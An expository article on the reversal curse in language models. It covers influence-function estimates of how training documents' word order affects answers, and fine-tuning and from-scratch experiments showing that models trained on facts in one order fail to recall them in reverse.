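# Word order, training-data influence and the reversal curse in language models

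## What does it mean for a training document to influence a model's answer?

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to produce A when given B, even though it has learned "A is B". In an example from Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, a model trained on "The capital of France is Paris" may correctly name the capital of France but fail to name the country whose capital is Paris. Researchers found a similar asymmetry when they estimated how much individual training documents contribute to a model's output. Documents that stated a fact in the opposite order to the question contributed little. Both findings bear on a long-running dispute about whether language models learn what texts mean or only how their words follow one another.

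### Next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output depends on its parameters, or weights, of which large models have billions. Most large models learn by next-token prediction. At each position in a training text the model computes a probability for every possible next token, using only the tokens before it, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Researchers call such models autoregressive. The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text $z$ with tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$ and weights $\theta$, it is

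$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta).$$

If each word in "The capital of France is Paris" counts as one token, the sum has six terms. The last contains the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and training on the sentence raises that probability. "France" is also a target, but the model predicts it from "The capital of" alone. The reverse question depends on the probability of "France" after "Paris", which no term in the sum contains.

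In symbols, training on "A is B" raises $p(B \mid A)$, the probability of B given A, while the reverse question turns on $p(A \mid B)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

Anyone with consistent probabilities for A and B could therefore calculate the probability of A given B from the probability of B given A, or the reverse, if they knew how common A and B are. The two probabilities can still differ. "The author of *Hamlet* was" has one correct continuation, whereas "Shakespeare was the author of" has dozens, so a low probability for *Hamlet* after the second phrase doesn't indicate ignorance.

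An autoregressive model computes each probability by running its weights on a different string of tokens. It does not apply Bayes' rule, and nothing in the loss forces the results to agree. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that where A always precedes B in the data, training raises $p(B \mid A)$ but gives no guarantee about $p(A \mid B)$. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) makes the more general point that a model that learns to compute a text's probability in one order need not arrive at the same probability in another. Because the same weights compute both directions, improving one could in principle improve the other, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

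### Influence as a counterfactual

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to the texts it learned from. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for this, describes the aim as finding the causal effect of each training item on a behaviour of interest. One way to make this precise is to pick a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion, and ask how adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of the completion. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington". Only the completion's tokens count towards the score, and their probabilities are conditioned on the prompt.

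The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to add it to the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same work for general readers, rules this out as too expensive because every candidate text would need its own training run. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They come from 1970s statistics. Grosse (2023) recounts in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* that their inventors wanted to know whether particular data points had an outsized effect on an analysis.

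The derivation turns a yes-or-no change into a gradual one. Give the candidate text $z$ a weight $\epsilon$ in the total training loss. At $\epsilon = 0$ the training data are as they were; in a corpus of $N$ texts, $\epsilon = 1/N$ corresponds to one added copy. As $\epsilon$ grows, the weights that minimise the total loss shift, and calculus gives the direction and speed of that shift at $\epsilon = 0$. A second step converts the shift in weights into a shift in the log-probability of the completion, $f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\theta)$. The result is

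$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

The first factor, $\nabla_\theta f$, is the query gradient. It has one number per parameter, showing how much the completion's log-probability would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the candidate text. With the minus sign in front, it gives the direction in which training on that text moves the weights. If this direction and the query gradient point the same way, training on the text makes the completion more likely.

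The matrix between the two gradients, $H^{-1}$, is the inverse of the curvature matrix (the Hessian), which measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their current values. One more text moves a parameter less where the curvature is high, because the rest of the data constrain that parameter more tightly. Suppose a model had a single parameter, a query gradient of 2 and a text gradient of −3. The formula would give 0.6 with a curvature of 10 and 0.06 with a curvature of 100. When Grosse and colleagues left out $H^{-1}$ and just multiplied the two gradients together, the top-ranked texts had no noticeable relation to the query.

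A positive score means that adding the text would raise the log-probability of the completion, and a negative score means that adding it would lower it. Published formulas differ in sign. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) estimate how much the loss on a query rises when a text is left out. Their formulas therefore have no minus sign, but a positive score still marks a text that helped. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang's 2017 paper, which brought the method into deep learning, used the opposite sign, as Sindlinger and colleagues note in a footnote.

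Grosse and colleagues interpret an influence score of 1 to mean that one added copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means the probability would rise by roughly a tenth. In their data, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions they plotted. So an answer usually draws on a great many texts, but their contributions are far from equal. On a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1 percent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all the positive influence, depending on the query. Dai and colleagues later divided each score by a measure of the size of the text's gradient, to keep texts with large gradients from dominating. The resulting numbers rank texts but no longer translate into changes in log-probability.

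### Making the calculation feasible

The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is more than $10^{21}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Earlier researchers approximated the inverse iteratively, often over thousands of steps that each took at least as much computation as a gradient, and the largest models they had managed were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature matrix from two small ones, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. It then re-estimates the curvature along each direction the small matrices define. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs,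 the full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while EK-FAC needs about 21 million numbers. Researchers fit it once per model and reuse it for every query. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, its scores matched a reference calculation about as closely as the older method's did, in far less time. This made it feasible to study four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

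To save computation, Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, and treated the attention layers, through which tokens exchange information, as fixed. The textbook derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Large networks do not meet that assumption, so they replaced $H$ with a closely related matrix that has no negative curvature and added a small constant to it. The resulting formula describes a small response around the finished weights, which full retraining might not reproduce.

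Dai and colleagues still use EK-FAC, as does *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) have since gone beyond 52 billion parameters with a different method. They compress the gradients of the training texts so that they can store them and reuse them for many queries, and they applied this to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples.

### Scanning real texts and scoring invented ones

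The formula needs only a query, a model and a candidate text, which can come from anywhere. One use is to scan the real training data for the texts with the highest influence on a given answer. Even with EK-FAC this takes a lot of computation, because every candidate needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for an entire corpus takes as much computation as training the model did. Grosse and colleagues first used a standard search technique to select the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. That biased the results towards shared wording, a serious defect when the aim is to find out whether influence depends on wording. They then scanned unfiltered data, using each gradient for many queries at a time (Grosse mentions about 50). Their scans covered at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, a fraction of the corpus, so they may well have missed texts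 with higher influence than any they found. As a check, they ran six queries built on famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, and in every case the top results contained the passage itself.

A scan can return only what the corpus contains, which limits what we can conclude from it. In the top results for the George Washington query, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. The model may learn little from text that puts the name first, or, as Grosse remarked, writers may simply put the phrase first more often.

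To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote new sentences and computed the influence each would have if it were added to the training data. No model is trained on these sentences; the formula uses their gradients just as it would for a real document. Their main example was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". The country and president are fictional, so the fact cannot already have been in the training data, and the researchers could change one thing at a time. Rewording the sentence while keeping the order of its parts left its influence on the matching query largely intact. Deleting the president's name brought the influence close to zero, so the score did not come from the mention of a president alone. Reversing the order of the parts also reduced the influence sharply.

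### Weights and prompts, wording and meaning

Influence here concerns knowledge that a model has acquired through training and holds in its weights, which researchers call in-weights knowledge. A model can also use information in the prompt, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) draws the usual contrast between learning from context and learning by adjusting weights. A model can get the same fact either way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In one condition, they trained an already trained model further on a hundred of these, which put the facts into its weights. In the other, they left the weights unchanged and put the whole set in the prompt. The model then had to choose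 between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

The model did better when the facts were in the prompt. This rules out the simplest explanation of the reversal curse, that models cannot infer "less dangerous" from "more dangerous". They often can when the sentence is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training on it.

The other distinction is between surface form and meaning. The surface form of a text is its words and their order. Its meaning here is what a person says by writing it, and two sentences share a meaning if they would be true in exactly the same circumstances. "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" have the same meaning but different surface forms. Sometimes changing the order does change the meaning, as in "the dog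 chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A good model must therefore be sensitive to word order, and this sensitivity needs explaining only where the order makes no difference to the fact.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) use a more demanding definition, in which meaning is the relation between a linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained on form alone cannot learn it. Experiments on word order do not test this claim, because a model could treat the two Astrobia sentences as interchangeable without any connection to a world beyond text. But interchangeability is a modest requirement, and one would expect any system that had learned the fact, rather than only the sentence, to meet it. If a fact's influence depends on the order of the words that state it, it is unclear what the model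 has learned.

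## What happens to a document's influence when the order of its fact is flipped?

Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of word order while reading the texts their scans returned for the George Washington query. For the smallest of their four models, with 810 million parameters, the top three texts were an encyclopedia-style account of the 1792 election, a passage about James Buchanan that continues into a list of presidents, and a trivia page about presidents before the US Constitution took effect. The top result of a separate search, limited to texts that shared distinctive words with the query, was a passage about the handover from Washington to John Adams. In all four texts, wording close to "first President of the United States" comes before the name. The top texts for the larger models had the same order, although their phrasing varied a good deal.

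The pattern is less strict than this suggests, because the passages are long and can mention the name more than once. The Buchanan text mentions Washington in its opening sentence, well before the list of presidents, which gives the office before the name. A single score for the whole passage doesn't show which mention produced it. This is another reason to test short invented sentences.

### Two invented facts

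Besides the sentence about Zorald Pfaff, first President of Astrobia, the researchers tested one about an invented substance called gleem, with the prompt "Gleem is composed of" and the completion "hydrogenium and oxium". Real facts gave similar patterns.

The effect is not limited to sentences of the form "A is B", since the gleem and Astrobia facts behaved alike. In the Astrobia sentence, "was" joins two descriptions of one person, and a writer can swap them without changing anything else. But to put gleem's ingredients first, a writer has to recast the sentence, for instance as "Hydrogenium and oxium make up gleem".

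For each fact the researchers scored six groups of possible training sentences against the matching query. An exact repeat of the query is a useful yardstick, because one part of its score is certain to count in its favour. With $f$ again standing for the log-probability of the completion, the training loss on the full sentence is $-\log p(\text{prompt}) - f$, and the influence formula splits into two terms:

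$$\mathcal{I}_f = \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f \;+\; \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(\text{prompt}).$$

The first term comes from training the model to predict the name after the prompt. It cannot be negative, because the matrix used for $H$ has no negative curvature. The second term comes from training the model to predict the words of the prompt itself.

Rewordings kept their influence as long as they preserved the meaning and the name still came after the other information, even though a reworded sentence contains no exact copy of $f$ and so is not guaranteed a high score. Grosse showed the Astrobia scores for three model sizes in a talk and remarked that rewording hardly changed them, which suggests that the influence does not depend on memorising a particular sentence.

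Removing the name had the opposite effect, and sentences without it scored close to zero. Deleting "Zorald Pfaff" from the exact repeat leaves only the prompt, whose score is the second term of the formula by itself. So practically all the influence of the original sentence comes from the first term, from training the model to produce "Zorald Pfaff" after the office and the country.

Two groups of sentences served as controls. In one, the researchers changed the meaning, as one might by making Pfaff the president of some other country, and the influence fell. It is therefore not enough for the name to come last; the text before it must also match the query. The other group was irrelevant text, which scored near zero. Had the method given every sentence a positive score, any remaining influence would have been hard to interpret.

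### The flipped sentence and the bare name

The researchers then reversed the sentence to "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". It has the same words as the original, so a method that only counts shared words would treat the two as equal. The influence dropped considerably, but not to zero.

By itself, this remaining influence would suggest that the model learns the fact from the reversed sentence, only less efficiently. A few reversed documents might then have the same effect as one in the matching order.

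The last group of sentences is evidence against that reading. The researchers kept the reversed order and the name but removed the rest of the relation, and the influence stayed the same. Removing the word "gleem" from the reversed gleem sentences also made essentially no difference.

The reason this comparison is so informative lies in how an autoregressive model scores a text. The log-probability of the reversed sentence is a sum of two parts:

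$$\log p(\text{name}) + \log p(\text{rest} \mid \text{name}).$$

A text's influence score is the sum of the scores of its parts. The model predicts the name before it processes the rest of the sentence, so the name contributes the same amount whether or not the rest follows. The influence of the reversed sentence therefore equals the influence of the bare name plus whatever training on "was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" adds. The reversed sentence and the bare name had matching scores, so training on those additional words contributed about zero, even though they are the only words in the sentence that convey who Pfaff was.

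It would be a strange coincidence if some of those words raised the score and others lowered it by the same amount for two unrelated facts and, for Astrobia, at three model sizes.

The bare name has some influence because the query scores the whole completion. "Zorald Pfaff" is an unusual string that a model has to produce piece by piece, and training on the name in any setting makes "Pfaff" more likely after "Zorald". That raises the completion's score a little, whatever the prompt was about. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) interprets the result in the same way, suggesting that examples in the reverse order seem to help only by making the string B more likely.

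In both orders, the influence comes from the point where the model predicts the name. It can use the office and country to make that prediction in the original sentence, but has no preceding words to use in the reversed one. Grosse and colleagues suspect the cause is how a network divides its layers between words it has read and words it is about to produce.

### English and Mandarin

Translation is a harder test because it involves a skill rather than a single fact. The query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion was its Mandarin translation. Of the hundred most influential texts, most had English statements followed by their Mandarin translations. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the order of the two languages in these texts, the influence fell by "at least an order of magnitude", and the remaining influence of some texts may have been noise. They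 show these results for the 52-billion-parameter model and report the same trend at other sizes.

The paper gives exact scores for one example, adapted from one of the top texts. It consists of five English sentences about a singer's career, each with a Mandarin translation. The last column below shows each score minus that of the Mandarin text alone.

| Version of the text | Influence | Influence minus the Mandarin-only score |
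|---|---|---|
| Each English sentence before its translation | 0.116 | 0.096 |
| Each Mandarin sentence before its English counterpart | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 | 0 |

The raw score falls from 0.116 to 0.030, a factor of 3.9, which is well short of the claimed tenfold drop. But a text in Mandarin helps a model produce Mandarin whether or not it contains a translation, just as the bare name helped with "Zorald Pfaff", and the Mandarin-only score indicates roughly how much. Subtracting that score leaves 0.096 and 0.010, a ratio of 9.6, though because the published figures are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 8.7 to 10.7. The example therefore roughly agrees with the tenfold claim only if one subtracts the effect of the Mandarin, which the paper does not mention doing. Presumably the claim rests on the other texts, and this one's score happened to fall less.

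The subtraction is also cruder here than in the Astrobia case, where the name came first, so the model predicted it under identical conditions with and without the rest of the sentence. In the swapped translation text, only the first Mandarin sentence has nothing before it. Each of the other four directly follows the English counterpart of the previous Mandarin sentence. The text therefore still moves from English to Mandarin four times, but a Mandarin sentence never comes immediately after the English sentence it translates.

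This makes the drop more informative than a simple comparison of "English first" with "Mandarin first". If the model needed only examples of switching from English to Mandarin, the swapped text would supply plenty. Those examples may account for some of the extra 0.010, but most of the original influence depended on having the right English sentence before the Mandarin.

### How close to zero?

Swapping the key phrases reduces influence, but not always to the "near-zero" level described in the paper's abstract. In the translation example, 26 percent of the influence remained after the flip. The captions to the Astrobia and gleem charts describe a significant reduction for flipped sentences, and use "near-zero" for sentences without the completion and for irrelevant text.

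The abstract's claim is right for a narrower quantity, the influence that remains when we exclude what the completion's own words contribute. By this measure, the reversed Astrobia and gleem sentences have almost no influence left, and the reversed translation text has about a tenth of what it had. The total influence is the right figure for judging whether a reversed document makes an answer more probable, which it does modestly, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the document teaches the model the fact in the direction the query needs.

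*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) cites Grosse and colleagues for the finding that training on a statement such as "A is in B" also raises the probability of "B is in A", and gives this as an example of a paradoxical result. If this finding refers to the influence that remains after the flip, the comparison with the bare name removes most of the paradox, because a model can become more likely to write a word without learning anything, true or false, about what the word refers to.

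Model size does not seem to matter much. Anthropic lists the four models at 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The preference for one order appeared at both ends of that range, even though other patterns of influence changed greatly with size. However, Grosse and colleagues leave open the possibility that full training could help a model generalize facts from one word order to another in ways their local approximation misses.

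### Later work on open models

The four models belong to Anthropic, which has not released their weights, so outside researchers cannot recompute the scores. A limited search found no repetition of the Astrobia, gleem or translation tests on an openly available model, though one may exist. Three later studies examine related questions in different ways.

Matelsky and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They measured influence directly in Phi-3, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. They trained the model briefly on one sentence, recorded how its loss on other sentences changed, and restored the original weights before training on the next. Their sentences used made-up words such as "klarbu" and "pimjon". One group contained a statement that A belongs to the set B, the same fact in the opposite order (B is a set that contains A), and the converse, that B belongs to the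 set A, which does not follow. Training on the first did not lead the model to favour the second over the third. This fits the Astrobia result, in that the effect of training carried over through the shared words but not through the relation between them.

Matelsky and colleagues' experiment is not a replication, though. They averaged the loss over every token in a sentence, so stock phrases like "belongs to the set of" count as much as the answer. The size of the training step is also a problem because, by their own derivation, a small step changes the loss on another sentence roughly in proportion to the product of the two gradients, without any correction for curvature. This is close to the simplified score that Grosse and colleagues tried and found useless for picking out relevant texts. Phi-3 also failed to combine "A is bigger than B" with "B is bigger than C" when it was trained on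 them as separate sentences. With so many failures, it's hard to tell how much is due to word order and how much to the method.

There is better evidence on the effect of rewording. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) varied the query instead of the training text. For birthplaces, the prompts included "[name] was born in" and "The birthplace of [name] is". The texts selected by the paper's own attribution method raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percent with the original prompts, and by 1.16 and 0.79 percent with the two rewordings. But these prompts only change the position of the person's name. The answer still comes last, and none of them requires the model to name the person given the place.

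*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, has nearly everything a proper replication would need. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, then tested whether attribution methods, including EK-FAC, could find the documents that stated each fact. In one task, the facts were functions that always return the same value. With one document per function, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70 percent of the time. With fifty documents per function, it recovered only 45 percent of them.

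Yu and colleagues also added misleading one-line texts that copied the query's format and ended in the right answer but named a different function. These lowered EK-FAC's success rate further. They resemble the Astrobia sentences with altered meaning, whose influence fell but, judging by the captions, did not disappear. Evidently, a text can gain influence from a matching answer and a similar form even when it is about something else. This is another reason to compare a flipped sentence's influence with that of the bare name rather than with zero.

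Yu and colleagues also found that if a model already predicts a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual training loss at that token is scaled by $1-p$. In one case, this left a document that stated the relevant fact ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, and a different loss function moved it up to 12th. This effect may explain why "of the" seemed to contribute nothing after "Zorald Pfaff", but it can't explain why "Astrobia" did, because no model could confidently predict that word the first time it encounters it. Yu and colleagues also identified a problem in long documents, where irrelevant tokens can outweigh the few that matter, but this is unlikely to have much effect in sentences of a dozen words.

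Their benchmark does not vary word order. Each document about a function must state the fact in at least two forms, such as a table and a line of code, but the writing instructions do not specify whether the function or its value comes first. A version with separate sets of function-first, value-first and value-only documents would repeat the Astrobia comparison on a model that anyone can download.

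## Do models trained on a fact in one order fail to give it in the other?

The Astrobia and gleem scores are only estimates. A direct test requires training a model on facts in one order and asking about them in both. Two groups published such tests in September 2023, and both found accuracy close to zero in the untrained order.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, had discovered it while working on *Taken out of context* (2023), a paper on measuring situational awareness (roughly, what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances). That paper's reference list includes a manuscript in preparation called "The curse of reversal", dated August 2023. Grosse and colleagues released their influence study the same month.

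### Invented people

For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of fictitious people, then randomly divided these facts into three subsets of 30. The first subset always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The second always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third stated each fact in both orders, though never in the same document, and served only as extra training material. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

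The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these documents. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. They tested each fact with prompts whose wording did not occur in the training documents, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected name or description. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 model and for a later run that fine-tuned the smallest one on more documents.

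| Order in training | Model and dataset | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 175 billion parameters, 3,600 documents | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 175 billion parameters, 3,600 documents | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 350 million parameters, 40,000 documents | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 350 million parameters, 40,000 documents | 99.9% | 0.0% |

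In the trained order, the model scores lower on name-first facts partly because of the marking, which requires it to reproduce a whole description rather than just a name.

Exact matching could also hide partial learning. Suppose Daphne Barrington's name appeared only at the start of sentences in training, while other people's names appeared after descriptions. Asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model may answer with one of those other names, even if training has made the correct name more likely.

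To check this, the researchers gave the model descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. The random name is a baseline, like the bare name in the Astrobia test. Any difference between the two log-probabilities should reflect what the model has learned about which name belongs to which description.

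They found no sign of such learning. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and correct and random names did not differ significantly in likelihood in any of the twelve runs. In eleven runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

Each run compared only 30 facts, so a small gain could have gone undetected. Judging by the differences and p-values in *The Reversal Curse*, a gap in log-probability had to be at least about 1 to be significant in a single run. But even a gain of that size would leave the model very unlikely to produce the right name, because the correct names typically had log-probabilities of around −10.5, or about one chance in 36,000. After the same amount of training on description-first facts, the largest model produced the right name almost every time.

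### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to show that something never happens, because a training set-up they didn't try might have worked. They therefore tried several set-ups that gave the model a better chance of giving the fact in the other order.

Neither model size, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, nor training settings made a difference. The researchers tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and twelve on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model. They had included paraphrases because their earlier work found that rewording a fact many times lets a model use it more flexibly, but here the paraphrases helped only in the trained order.

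The facts that appeared in both orders were meant to teach the model that a statement and its reverse tend to occur in the same body of text. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a large collection of text that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" too. A model that had learned this pattern should give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B", even if it is trained only to predict text and not to say what is true. Thirty facts in both orders did not produce this effect, and neither did the many that GPT-3's original training data must have contained.

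The run with 40,000 documents used 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact. It was a single run on the smallest model. The results for name-first facts are hard to interpret because accuracy was low in both directions. The researchers suspect that the greater variety of phrasings made an exact match less likely. The results for description-first facts are clearer, with accuracy of 99.9 percent in one direction and zero in the other.

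They also replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead learns a string of numbers to place in front of every input. They trained a Llama-1 model this way on 30 variations of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, but it predicted her name no better after her description than after someone else's.

None of these changes added training examples that put the description before the name for the people in the name-first test, or the name first for the others. More data, more variety and a bigger model did not make up for the missing order, at least over this range.

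### Reversed instructions

The failure also occurs with sentences that don't identify a person. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with the answer "Charlotte's Web", and turned them into instructions to answer each question with its paired answer. In one dataset, the instructions gave the question first. In the other, they gave the answer first, in the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed directly by its answer. For the remaining 100, it contained only the instruction, and the researchers tested whether the model would follow it.

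Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered more than 80 percent of these held-out questions correctly when the instructions had named the question first, but less than 7 percent when the instructions had named the answer first. The researchers attribute even those correct answers to chance, because the questions are similar and an answer the model learned for one sometimes fits another. Longer training did not help. In the run they plot, accuracy fluctuated between 0 and 7 percent.

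The experiment with invented people included thirty facts in both orders, which might have been too few for a model to pick up the pattern. In this experiment, the training data paired 1,000 answer-first instructions with the question-first exchanges they call for, and the models still did not extend the pattern to the other 100 instructions.

### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning might still explain the failure. It adds a few thousand short documents to the vast amount of text a model has already seen, and the model may learn them only shallowly, in a form it can use in one way. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew everything the models had learned from. They worked independently of Berglund and colleagues and published a few days later.

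Allen-Zhu and Li's standard dataset describes 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, with wording drawn from about 50 templates, and begins with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." After training models on these biographies, they fine-tuned the models on questions that give attributes and ask for the name, a task they call inverse search. They used questions about half of the people for fine-tuning and tested the models on the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

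The question had ten versions. The hardest gave only a birth date and asked for a full name, and the easiest gave all six attributes and asked for only a first name. Accuracy was near zero even on the easiest version. There were 400 possible first names, so a random guess would be right one time in 400.

A low score is partly unavoidable on some of the questions. The dataset has 100,000 people but only 67,200 possible birth dates, so even a perfect index would find the right person from a birth date alone only about half the time. That is still far above zero, and all six attributes together almost always identify one person.

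The models had learned the facts. When the training data contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences in shuffled order, models fine-tuned on ordinary questions such as "Which city was Anya Briar Forger born in?" answered over 96.6 percent correctly for people in the test half. The same trained models failed when the question gave a person's attributes and asked for the name.

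Allen-Zhu and Li found the same result with three model designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral), with models up to 5.5 times as large, and with data on up to 5 million people. Mixing the questions into the training data from the start did not help. A lack of exposure does not easily explain the result, because training in the standard set-up covered nearly 4 billion tokens. That is about 39,000 tokens per person, enough to repeat a six-sentence biography several hundred times.

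Inverse search worked better only when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies to put some attributes before the first appearance of the name. In the mildest version, the text opened with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and the name began the second sentence. In the most extreme version, the name came at the end. They note that the task is then no longer a reversal, because the training text already gives attributes before the name, as the question does.

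Only the name's first appearance seems to matter. Another of their datasets repeated the full name at the start of every sentence and shuffled the sentences, so the name often came directly after a birth date or a university. Accuracy on inverse search still stayed near zero, probably because from the second sentence on, a model can copy the name from earlier in the text instead of working it out from the date. So the model has to need B in order to predict A, and merely placing B before A somewhere in a document is not enough.

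Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period." That claim is too broad for experiments on biographies written from templates, but the narrower result, that models trained on a fact in one order fail to give it in the other, has since held up in small models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on forward facts alone and got near-zero reverse accuracy. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the gap. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, state more generally that training must at some point make the model predict the answer to the reverse question.

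### Real people, novels and idioms

Both groups also tested finished commercial models on real facts. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It identified the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33 percent of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

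These are the best-known numbers from the paper, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts. One reason is that the two percentages cover different sets of questions. The 79 percent appears to be a share of 2,000 questions, two for each celebrity, while the 33 percent is a share of the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. On those pairs, its score for naming the parent is 100 percent by construction. This selection makes sense because a model can only be tested on reversing a fact it knows, but any lucky answers in the first round also widen the gap.

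The 33 percent figure also depends on the scoring. A parent may have several children, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a success if any answer named the celebrity. Elsewhere in the paper, and in their post about it, Berglund and colleagues give the figure as 28 percent instead. They note in the post that GPT-4 sometimes gets the Tom Cruise example right with a different prompt. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

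A more basic problem is that outsiders do not know what GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suspect that texts seldom mention the parent before the celebrity, which would make the result a case of the reversal curse, but they could not check this. The training data may have contained both orders for any given pair. If it did, a success does not show that the model reversed the fact, and a failure needs another explanation. People also write far more about celebrities than about their parents, as with Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

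Some of GPT-4's failures might also have been refusals to give answers it could have produced, since OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals and the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". The researchers therefore put the questions to Llama-1 models that had not had such training. All were much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals cannot explain the whole gap.

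Allen-Zhu and Li ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. For one, which has much the same weaknesses as the celebrity test, they picked 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies whose birth dates GPT-3.5 could give. GPT-4 gave the birth date for 99 percent of these people, but named only 42 percent of them when given their birth date, birthplace and occupation.

Their tests on fixed texts are more convincing. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent of the time. The novel's sentences have only one order, so there is much less doubt about what the training data contained, and neither privacy nor the fame of one party can explain the difference. But this is a test of recitation, and a person who knows a passage by heart would also struggle to recite it backwards. A sentence also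 does not determine the one before it in the way that a unique description determines a person's name.

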